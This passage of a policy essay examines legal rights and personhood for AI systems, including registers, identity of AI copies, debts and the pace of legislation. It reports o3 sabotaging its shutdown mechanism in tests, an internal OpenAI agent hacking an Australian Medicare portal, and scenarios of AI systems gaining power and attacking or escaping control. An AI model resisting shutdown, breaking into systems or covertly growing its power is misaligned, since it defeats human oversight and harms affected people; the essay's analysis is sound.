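This seems a good answer to Bengio's claim as he worded it, because a right to exist does not imply a right to keep running. But Bengio could reply that even a lawful suspension becomes harder once officials have to defend it in court, and that they might hesitate when they need to act within minutes. A thief or a careless employee could also restart a stored system that officials had stopped. And a system with an urgent goal may resist suspension as strongly as deletion.

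Alexander and Simon think rights could make the switch easier to use. They compare a cooperative suspect, whom police can detain with some paperwork, with a minefield, which has no rights but is much more dangerous to deal with. The illustration partly supports them. If an off-switch has a 40 percent chance of stopping an attack, and an AI system that is stopped gains nothing, the expected gain from attacking falls from 15 to 9 (0.6 × 15), so trade worth 10 is enough to make peace the better option. But if owners can use the switch for any reason, the AI system cannot count on being there for the next round, and *d* falls as well. A rule that allows suspension only for safety, with a fair procedure before or after, would deter attacks without making trade seem so insecure.

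Salib and Goldstein's smaller package also leaves unclear when shutting down an AI system would be lawful, so a legislature that adopted it would have to specify this. The package includes no general right to keep running, but an AI system that could sue people for deliberately destroying it might well sue an owner who deleted it. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes "patchy rights", which would be full in some areas and absent in others. For example, AI systems whose moral status was uncertain might have full protection against murder, but officials who followed the required process could pause or modify them far more easily than they could detain a human.

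Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models qualify as natural persons, and they do not recommend building systems that would. They describe a ban on such systems as a possible plan A and their own proposal as plan B.

### Rights that could ease a takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, caution that some rights could make it easier for AI systems to take over. Money is the obvious concern, because an AI system with its own money could buy political influence, or computing power to make itself more capable. Harari notes, in a statement read out in HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, that a legal person can make donations.

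Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. A moderately powerful AI system might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to grow stronger and attack once it no longer needed humans or feared them. They would therefore withhold some rights that humans have:

- **Self-improvement.** An AI system might become much more capable very quickly, and humans who expected this would have a reason to attack first.
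- **Reproduction.** AI systems can copy themselves in moments and could soon outnumber humans.
- **Privacy.** An AI system could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and two sides that cannot judge each other's strength find it harder to compromise.

They take no firm view on the right to vote. Foreign companies and many immigrants have secure contracts and property without it.

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or spend their money on weapons or political influence. They would have to keep records of how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Ordinary damages would be too low to enforce these duties, because an AI system that secretly improved itself might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much the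 breach helped the system escape control.

They argue that the remaining risk is worth accepting because a moderately powerful AI system without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so rights could at worst postpone the conflict and make it more destructive. This follows from treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. If humans and AI systems would have left each other alone without new rights, or if humans could have kept control, then giving AI systems money and legal protection might create a new danger.

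The timing is difficult for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, since weak AI systems could do little harm with them. They recognise that rights might be hard to withdraw once AI systems were part of everyday commerce, but expect people to unite to withdraw them after a serious attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, which would leave less room to correct a mistake.

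Legislators who wanted to act early would also face reluctant voters. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* reports a June 2026 poll of registered voters in which 77 percent said that AI should always remain a tool under human control, and only 11 percent thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The institute, which Tegmark chairs, campaigns against AI personhood but did not run the poll. If most voters still felt this way after a legislature granted the rights, AI systems would have reason to doubt that the rights would last.

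## The tests, registers and hearings such a law would need

Any law that gave AI systems rights or duties would require officials to decide which systems it covered, tell them apart and settle disputes about them. Critics doubt that any administration could do this for millions of systems. Following one system through the process makes the amount of work easier to judge.

Suppose a legislature lets AI agents own money, sign contracts and answer for their debts in their own names. A grain wholesaler uses an agent to sell flour, and the agent applies for this status. An official decides whether it qualifies and, because many copies of it may run at once, which copies the application covers. The official then enters the agent in a register, someone becomes its representative, and the agent keeps records of what it does. If it sells flour with traces of peanut to a bakery, a court holds a hearing.

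### Whether the agent qualifies

The legislature could base its test on what a system can do, on whether it is conscious, or on the role it will play.

In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, leans towards testing for ability. Forrest defines sentience in an AI system as a combination of intelligence, including the ability to solve new problems, and awareness of itself and its place in the world. A system could meet this definition without being able to feel pain or enjoy a sunset.

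Examiners could already check the first part, whether a system can solve new problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. That would count as solving a new problem, though it is unclear which of the agents would pass the test. Self-awareness is much harder to examine, because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one. Where nobody can tell whether an AI system is self-aware, Forrest would give it the benefit of the doubt, which would shorten the examination but admit many more systems.

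Ability is a sensible test for duties. An agent that cannot understand a warranty should not give one, and examiners can check this by asking it to interpret some contracts. But the law protects infants, who can solve very few problems, so ability is a poor test for protection from harm.

Alexander and colleagues base that kind of protection on consciousness and moral agency, and they list four difficulties: choosing the criteria, defining them, detecting which systems meet them and working out which rights follow. They reply that nearly everyone would accept a being as a person if it were both conscious and able to act on moral reasons. Theories of consciousness disagree, but many of their indicators are compatible, so a system that satisfied most of the leading theories would have a strong claim. This helps with the clearest cases, but a system that satisfied half the theories would still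 need a long and expensive hearing.

Alexander and colleagues use refugee law as their precedent. The drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed about whether a refugee had to be fleeing persecution, and about how an official could tell that someone's fear was well founded. They settled on a definition anyway, the United Nations wrote a handbook for the officials who apply it, and a 1969 African convention extended it to people fleeing war. Alexander and colleagues think consciousness may be easier to detect in an AI system than a well-founded fear is in an asylum seeker, because people design the system's architecture.

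The asylum precedent shows that officials can apply a contested definition for 75 years. But they examine claims case by case, and asylum systems are known for their backlogs. An AI system, unlike an asylum seeker, could also produce a thousand identical applicants in a minute.

A test based on role avoids these questions. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes letting an AI system act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control. Officials would check the operating company's purpose, who controls it and how it would be unwound, and could find most of this in its documents. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. This test is the easiest to administer. Brensing defends the scheme partly as a precaution in case AI systems turn out to be conscious, but a status that humans can revoke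 would give a conscious system little protection.

Alexander and colleagues explain that one test cannot decide both whether an AI system should have company-style status and whether it is a natural person, because the law creates fictional persons, such as companies, but only recognises natural ones. In their example, a court can dissolve Grandpa's art supply business but cannot dissolve Grandpa. Lawmakers can therefore set whatever conditions they like for company-style status, but they can be wrong about whether a system is a natural person.

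They also reject upgrading a fictional person into a natural one. If the flour agent had traded under a company-style status for ten years, its good record would show that it kept its contracts, but it would still have to pass a different examination to claim a right to exist.

### One agent or many

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and two co-authors imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap models to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can identify the copy that approved the connection. The story has one AI offender, eighteen, or dozens, depending on how one counts.

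The flour agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it runs on a stored model that thousands of businesses use and sets its prices with the help of another company's AI system.

| What the law counts as one agent | What it includes | Effect on the bakery's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model | Every copy running from the same weights, for every customer | Other businesses' agents share the debt |
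| Instance | One running copy | The copy that signed may have ended minutes later, owning nothing |
| Account | Every copy working under the wholesaler's login | The bakery can claim what the account holds, but the wholesaler can open another |
| Team | Every system that worked on the sale, including the pricing system | The bakery must find out which systems took part that day |

The best answer depends on the purpose. A safety defect is often in the stored model, so a recall should cover every copy of that model. A contract is better tied to the account, which can hold the money and the wholesaler's instructions.

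Punishment is the hardest case. Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals. Thin identity is enough for suing the owner, but deterring the AI agent itself requires thick identity, because the penalty has to fall on the unit that has the goals.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is equally happy when either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before the court can take it. A court would have to treat selfish twins as two people and devoted twins as one, so it would need to know which kind of twins it was dealing with.

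There is a little evidence about which kind AI models resemble. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", an effect the researchers did not find in other models. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and his co-authors infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, but the models may instead have been sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Either way, results from a few models in one kind of test are too little to support a general rule for counting.

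### What happens to debts when an agent copies itself

Suppose the flour agent has $300,000, owes the bakery $900,000, and makes a copy of itself. If the copy starts free of debt, the agent can send it the money and leave the bakery with nothing to collect from the agent. If both owe the debt, the bakery still has only $300,000 to collect. Courts can already reverse transfers that a debtor makes to escape creditors, which would help if the bakery acted before the copy spent the money.

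Rights are harder to divide than money. The two copies cannot each own the whole $300,000, but each could claim a full right not to be deleted. If the law had given the agent a vote, the agent could get a thousand votes by making 999 copies of itself.

Editing causes a different problem. The wholesaler might update the model in April, rewrite its instructions in May and clear its memory in June. If an edit creates a new agent, the wholesaler can cancel debts by editing. If no edit does, a system that shares nothing with the one that signed the contract could still owe the money. The second result is acceptable for debts, since a company still owes its lenders after all its staff have left. It is less acceptable for a right to exist, because a large enough edit might end the being that held it. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when an update is more like learning and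 when it is more like replacing one individual with another.

When two companies merge, the merged company normally takes over the debts of both. The same rule could work for two agents that pooled their money, although the richer agent's creditors would have to share its fund with the other's. The rule would not settle whether two systems that each had a right to exist now shared a single right, or whether the merger had destroyed one of them.

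Lawmakers can avoid most of the trouble over debts by assigning them to a fund or company instead of the model, as Delaware's draft does. Alexander and colleagues prefer natural personhood for some future systems, but they concede that legal fictions let lawmakers write such a rule without first determining what an AI individual is.

### A register of keys

Arbel and his co-authors build their proposed company form, the A-corp, on this advantage. A human owner sets up the A-corp, puts money into it and gives an AI manager its digital key, a secret code that proves the A-corp has authorised an action. The manager can give copies limited permissions, for example letting one read emails and another spend up to $100. A copy has only the money and authority the manager grants it.

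A national register would list each A-corp's owner and the public half of its key, which anyone could use to check a signature. When the flour agent offered a contract, the bakery's software would check the signature and whether the agent had authority to sign for that amount. The A-corp could not later argue that a copy had exceeded its instructions, because the law would recognise only the A-corp and anything signed with its key.

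Such a check takes a fraction of a second, and web browsers already make billions of similar ones a day to confirm that websites are genuine. Arbel and his co-authors therefore think the register "need not be institutionally onerous". The fees and capital each A-corp requires would also discourage people from creating a separate one for every instance.

Arbel and his co-authors expect thick identity to follow without officials having to count anything. A manager that shares its key with a system pursuing different goals may lose the fund, so it has a reason to choose carefully. A-corps whose managers choose badly run out of money and can no longer pay for computing power. This is plausible over many years, but a failing A-corp may leave creditors such as the bakery unpaid. The proposal adds to this risk because it would normally shield owners from liability, although Arbel and his co-authors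 would reconsider the shield if experience showed that owners should pay more.

A voluntary register, like Delaware's sandbox, would miss anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Arbel and his co-authors would therefore eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for public-facing business, and businesses that deal with those agents to check their credentials. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. Much of the administrative work would then move from the state to private companies, whose costs would not appear in the register's budget.

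On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

Alexander and colleagues suggest an "existence certificate" for natural personhood, modelled on a passport or nationality certificate. They point out that 175 of the 198 countries in a World Bank dataset have national identity systems, 161 of them digital. These systems show that governments can issue certificates in large numbers. But before issuing an existence certificate, an official would need the result of an investigation into whether the AI system is a person, which a registrar of births does not need for a baby.

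### Checking the action instead of the agent

Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, would require proof of identity when a machine acts, not when it joins a register. A register of five million dormant entries would therefore not be a legal event. Every machine would have to be linked to a person or company that can answer for it. A machine without that link would stay inactive, and no machine would become a legal person.

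How strong the proof must be depends on the action. In Kurz's notation, *A* ≈ *f*(*δ* · *κ*), where *A* is the assurance required, *δ* is how open the action is to deception and *κ* is how serious its consequences are. If either *δ* or *κ* is close to zero, a name or contact address is enough. Asking the price of flour would require almost no proof, while signing a $300,000 contract would require good evidence of who stands behind the agent and what it is allowed to sign. The proof also needs to cover only facts relevant to the action. For example, a shop selling alcohol needs the buyer's date of birth but not their address.

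Kurz sorts machines into three classes:

- M1 machines follow fixed rules, and no AI model takes part in their decisions.
- M2 machines use an AI model but stay within a task that humans have set.
- M3 is reserved for future machines that set goals beyond any such task.

The flour agent is in M2 as long as it sells flour. If it decided on its own to buy farmland, it would move to M3. Machines in either class would be allowed to act only if somebody could stop them or recover from their mistakes. An M1 machine whose code nobody can change would be allowed to run without such a control, because people can work out in advance how much harm it could do and set aside money to cover it.

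This scheme answers part of the objection, because a dormant or harmless agent takes up hardly any official time. But it replaces one check per agent with a check for each important action, and a busy agent may take thousands a day. Software would have to do nearly all the checking, and somebody would have to decide beforehand how serious each kind of action is.

### Representatives, records and hearings

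The flour agent also needs someone to accept court papers and answer questions. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that non-human legal persons have always worked through human officeholders. Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments, companies and rivers all had people the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human behind them. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more.

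If the agent has only duties, the wholesaler is the obvious representative, because it has the money and the records and will lose something if the bakery wins. But if the agent has a right not to be deleted, it may need protection from the wholesaler. The agent would then need an independent guardian, as the Whanganui River has. If one guardian could look after 200 systems, a million registered systems would need 5,000.

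It is also unclear how a guardian would know what the system wanted. Alexander and colleagues point out that a company's officers could promise to listen to an AI system, but the law does not treat an object's output as speech. The river's guardians can draw on the Māori community's long relationship with it, but guardians of a new piece of software would have no comparable tradition.

A representative is useful only if somebody has reliably identified it. Kurz therefore caps confidence in a company's identity at the level of confidence in the identities of the people who act for it, so a carefully checked company with an unknown director would no longer pass as well identified. If two directors must sign together, the one whose identity is less certain sets the cap. If either may sign alone, the company can put forward the one whose identity is more certain.

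The records have to show what was true when the agent acted and what other people could have known. Kurz would store both the date each fact took effect and the date somebody recorded it. Suppose the wholesaler cuts the agent's spending limit from $500,000 to $100,000 on 1 March, but the register does not show this until 5 March. On 3 March the agent signs a contract to buy $300,000 worth of wheat. With both dates, a court can see that the agent exceeded its limit and that the seller could not have known. The court still has to decide who bears the loss, but it does not have to spend days reconstructing the facts.

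Hearings are the hardest step to automate. Forrest expects people to ask judges to define the limits of any legal status AI systems receive. In the flour agent's case, the parties might argue about whether the agent should have qualified, which copy signed, what the laboratory report meant or whether a later edit had ended the agent. They might also dispute where to hold the hearing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this problem in 1981 when he asked who has jurisdiction over a robot whose body is in one place and whose thinking happens in another.

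The stakes also depend on the type of status. If officials wrongly strike a company-style agent off the register, its owner can claim compensation for the lost business. But wrongly withdrawing an AI system's status as a natural person may allow somebody to destroy that person, so the hearing would need the full safeguards of due process.

### Recording and examining

The Navier–Stokes run, in which 10,000 agents ran for less than four days, shows how large the burden could become. If officials spent one hour reviewing each agent, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or five years' work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

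At $100 an hour the review would cost $1 million, which OpenAI could pay. But to finish within the 88 hours, about 114 officials would have had to work without a break. If the law required approval before the agents started, the review would delay the run, and the agents might change while they waited.

The five-year figure also depends on counting each instance. If the law counted the company that ran them, there would be one file. Under Kurz's scheme, agents that only worked on a proof and signed nothing might need hardly any checks. The figure is therefore a good argument against examining every instance, but not against registering the business responsible for them.

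Supporters can reply that Delaware already has nearly 2.3 million businesses on its register, which is a good answer to worries about storing records. But Delaware's officials do not examine each business. Examining each one for an hour would take one person about 1,150 years of full-time work. An ordinary LLC's certificate gives a name, the address of a registered office, and the name and address of an agent who can receive court papers. The officials check that the form is complete and the name is available, but they do not investigate who owns the business, whether it can pay its debts or whether its managers are competent.

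People who deal with a company do some of the checking themselves when they need to. Before lending to an LLC, a bank looks it up in the register, identifies its managers and confirms that they have authority to borrow. The committee that would vet each of Delaware's AICs would work more like a bank than a registrar, so the size of the company register is little evidence of how many AICs the committee could handle.

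A legislature could also let officials register first and examine only when a problem arises. The US Copyright Office has worked this way. Forrest recounts that it registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, an illustrated book by Kris Kashtanova, then revoked the registration after deciding that the AI image generator Midjourney had made the pictures.

Accepting registration forms without examining each agent could save a lot of work. Examining a million AI agents for an hour each would take one person 500 years. If officials accepted the forms instead, and 1 percent of the agents ended up in a dispute that took ten hours to settle, the disputes would take 50 years. But victims, such as a bakery, might discover a problem before officials do, so this approach works best when each agent has enough money or insurance to pay for its mistakes.

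If an examination is required beforehand, officials could examine the stored model once instead of each instance, much as regulators approve a type of car and not every car. A thorough examination of 2,000 hours would take one person a year, a fifth of the time needed for hurried reviews of 10,000 instances. This approach would suit tests of general ability, and perhaps tests of consciousness if consciousness depends on architecture. It would miss faults that come from an owner's instructions or an agent's memory, so officials would still need to spot-check agents in use.

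Even with these savings, someone would still have to examine systems that claim natural personhood. The legislature could not let owners certify whether their systems are conscious, because an owner who wanted to keep deleting a system would have a strong incentive to say that it was not. Officials also could not wait for a complaint, because a system without legal status would have no right to bring one.

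## Whether legislation can keep pace with machines

Even a well-run register is of little use if the law behind it no longer fits the AI systems it covers. People who say that legislation cannot keep pace with AI often conflate three claims: that statutes arrive late, that their definitions go out of date, and that enforcement is too slow or too weak for very capable systems. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a legislature would respond to each differently.

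### Eight years in Brussels, four and a half in Delaware

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that legislation has "a well-known tendency to lag behind technology", but gave no figures. In the EU, just over eight years passed between Delvaux's draft report of May 2016 and the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024. The Act does not provide for electronic persons. Delaware has been quicker, as its legislature asked for a sandbox in June 2025 and had a draft bill a year later. If it passes the bill in mid-2027, the 30-month trial will end around the end of 2029, four and a half years after the request.

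One common measure of AI progress is how long a human programmer would need to do the software tasks a model can complete. The table lists figures on this measure from the newsletter Understanding AI beside the legal steps from the same years.

| Date | The law | Task length of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Delvaux's draft proposes electronic persons | No comparable figure |
| March 2023 | The EU is negotiating its AI Act | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
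| December 2024 | The AI Act has been in force for four months | 40 minutes (o1) |
| August 2025 | Delaware is designing its sandbox | 3 hours (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | Delaware's draft bill is four months away | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Mid-2027 | Delaware could pass the bill | Unknown |
| End of 2029 | Delaware's trial would end | Unknown |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, task length grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every five months. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Its estimates for recent models have wide margins of error, but an eight-year legislative process would be slow by comparison even with the largest plausible error.

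Progress has since sped up, at least at one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current speed-up comes from AI helping with the research.

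If that pace merely held, Delaware's 30-month trial would cover as much progress as 57 months did before (30 × 1.9), or 42 months using the figure for all developers (30 × 1.4). The effect on an agent that sells flour may be smaller. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

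Statutes do arrive late, but the EU's eight years are a poor measure of how long a law takes to write, because the Parliament changed its mind about electronic persons in 2020 and the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. The delay also helped. A law passed in 2017 would have created a status for robots with bodies. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, so legislators had time to add rules for general-purpose models that the Commission's proposal had lacked.

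Legislatures can also move fast when they agree. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that regulating artificial general intelligence (AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks) might likewise require a shock, an "AGI Sputnik" that makes the prospect obvious to voters and politicians. Goertzel and Pitt thought it dangerous to wait for one, because human-level AI might follow soon after the shock and a treaty would take considerably longer to negotiate.

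The harm from a delay depends on which law applies in the meantime. If Delaware never passes its bill, the bakery with the contaminated flour can still sue the wholesaler, so it loses little. The plan to give AI systems rights so that they have something to lose is much more vulnerable to delay. Salib and Goldstein want those rights in place while humans could still win a fight against AI systems, and no existing law would serve the same purpose until the statute passed.

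### Definitions that stop fitting

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots shows how quickly a definition can age. It listed five characteristics of a smart robot:

- It acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it analyses those data.
- It learns from experience and interaction, though the Parliament made this criterion optional.
- It has at least a minor physical support.
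- It adapts its behaviour to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

Applied to machines in use in 2026, the list gives some odd results.

| System | Smart robot? | Could it commit its owner to a large contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner that maps the living room | Yes | No |
| Care robot that lifts patients | Yes | Probably not |
| Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market | No, it has no body | Yes |
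| The agent that sells flour | No, it has no body | Yes |

If the flour agent's server counts as its physical support, as a lawyer could argue, then almost any program that responds to its surroundings would qualify, including a spam filter. The Parliament wanted electronic personality for at least the most sophisticated robots, which might not have included the vacuum cleaner, but it never said how to measure sophistication.

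A numerical threshold for legal status could also be hard to apply. If a legislature gave legal status to any system that could complete tasks that take humans more than 16 hours, officials would need a reliable way to measure this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate, and by January 2026 METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Officials would therefore be least certain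 about the systems the legislature meant the rule to cover.

The AI Act uses a threshold that is easier to check. It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most heavily regulated class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers know how much computing they used, so there is little to dispute. But this threshold becomes outdated in a different way. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing, so models that would once have exceeded the threshold fall below it.

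According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt argued that no clear line separates narrow AI from general AI and that attempts to draw one have failed. A statute that gave rights to "artificial general intelligence", defined by general ability, would also leave courts to decide which systems qualify.

Definitions based on a role last longer. Delaware's draft defines an AIC by whether an AI agent manages its business, and an agent built in 2030 could fit that description as well as one built in 2026. Similarly, ordinary company law covered railways and now covers software firms because it does not define a company by what it makes. But a role-based definition cannot show which systems deserve protection for their own sake. It also misses any system that has no official role, including one that caused a diplomatic and political row in 2026.

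### Ninety-two days in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

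Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Date | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
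| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable |
| 19 September | 92 | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The government was not especially quick either. OpenAI's message sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public until staff did their daily check.

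A reporting deadline would have removed part of the delay. The EU's data protection law, for instance, generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach after they become aware of it. If a similar rule had covered this breach and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Such a rule is simple to write and does not depend on how capable the agent is.

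The first 54 days are harder to remove, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. OpenAI found the breach by looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A person who spent one second on each run would need almost 32 years to review one billion. Software has to do nearly all of this searching, whoever is legally responsible for it.

Australian officials knew about the general danger. On 24 July the country's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), warned businesses and government about capable AI agents. The warning followed a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. The Medicare breach had happened five weeks before the warning, but the agency had no way of knowing about it.

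Legal status for the agent would have made little difference, because OpenAI was easy to identify and could pay for the damage. A register of AI agents that do business with the public would not have listed an agent on an internal research run. A legal duty on the agent might have helped, but only if the law covered unreleased systems and OpenAI had trained the agent to obey it, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

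The breach was also a fairly easy case, because the developer found it, told the government and apologised. An agent that erased its traces or a developer that said nothing would have been harder to catch.

### When humans can no longer do the enforcing

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that law could contain much more capable systems. They argue that some of these systems may never adopt cooperative values, however well society treats them, so any plan to integrate AI into society needs strong enforcement. But even if AI systems gain power slowly, they eventually have so much that humans and simpler programs can't enforce the rules alone. Other AI systems that reliably respect human values would have to help. The plan therefore works only if the transition is gradual and people already know how to build safe AI systems.

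Sotala and Yampolskiy call a transition gradual if AI systems become far more powerful than humans but slowly enough for humans to keep correcting their mistakes. They call it fast if an AI system takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Other writers had used "fast" only for transitions that take months, but Sotala and Yampolskiy chose a longer period because they thought even a few years might be too short for society to react. Delaware's four and a half years suggest they were right to do so.

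METR's finding does not settle which kind of transition is under way. A doubled pace is compatible with years of adjustment, although METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that what he calls a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. Extrapolating from one company's recent progress is risky, and he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that even a transition that looks gradual for ten years might then speed up after a breakthrough in hardware.

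Their other condition is that safe AI systems do the enforcing. They reason that if people could build such systems, a good design might produce a good outcome even in a fast transition, so they would put effort into building safe systems before legal integration. This is persuasive for systems that can outwit any human inspector, but less so for the AI agents of 2026, most of which depend on bank accounts, data centres and owners that a court can reach. If a court orders the flour agent's account frozen, the bank has to obey, but the order works whatever the agent's values are.

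Supervising developers may also take fewer people than supervising agents. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating the exercise four times a year at each of ten leading developers would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people each working 46 weeks a year. That is a small office by the standards of financial regulation, though the staff would need rare skills and, unlike METR, a legal power to demand data and publish what they found.

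Inspectors with good access can still report late. Anthropic has set its own threshold, which is meant to give early warning of risks from AI-driven research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, 113 days later. The delay came from the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed the company's own threshold, not from slow legislation.

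AI systems could also help with inspections. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman for machine inspectors that enforce treaties. The inspector could see everything, including state secrets, but could report only violations. A similar inspector inside an AI company might tell a regulator that a model had crossed a threshold without revealing how the company trained it, which would ease the conflict over redactions. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, so the proposal depends on solving the same problem, still unsolved, of building AI systems that people can rely on.

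### Laws that expect to change

One way legislatures have dealt with fast-changing subjects is to write a broad standard and let courts apply it. The duty to take reasonable care, for example, needed little redrafting when the motor car arrived. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economist James Miller, who says literal rules are not enough because "legislators can't anticipate all possible contingencies". Miller was explaining why nobody can write down a complete set of values for a machine, but his remark also supports leaving room for judges. Under a broad standard, courts can also expect more care from more capable agents.

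But courts are slow and act after the harm. The creditors of the International Tin Council, which stopped paying its debts in 1985, waited until 1989 for a final ruling from the House of Lords. In four years, AI models went from failing most programming tasks to finishing a day's work, so a judgment on what was reasonable for one generation of agents might offer little guidance on the next.

Rules can change faster when a legislature sets the aim and lets a regulator fill in the details. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the computing threshold as technology develops, and the Parliament and the member states then normally have three months to object. This is much quicker than passing a new Act, but still slow when new models appear every few months. The lawyer Grant Wilson has proposed a similar arrangement in a global treaty, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call possibly the most detailed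 plan of its kind. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and if it had, states would have to regulate it or even ban it temporarily. An obvious worry about delegation is lobbying, because companies that would gain or lose from a threshold have a strong incentive to press the people who set it, and a regulator's decision attracts less public attention than a vote in parliament.

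Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a law. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years, and until then the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. Delaware's draft would expire 36 months after enactment. An expiry date protects against a bad law surviving through neglect, but a useful law can also lapse because legislators are busy or divided.

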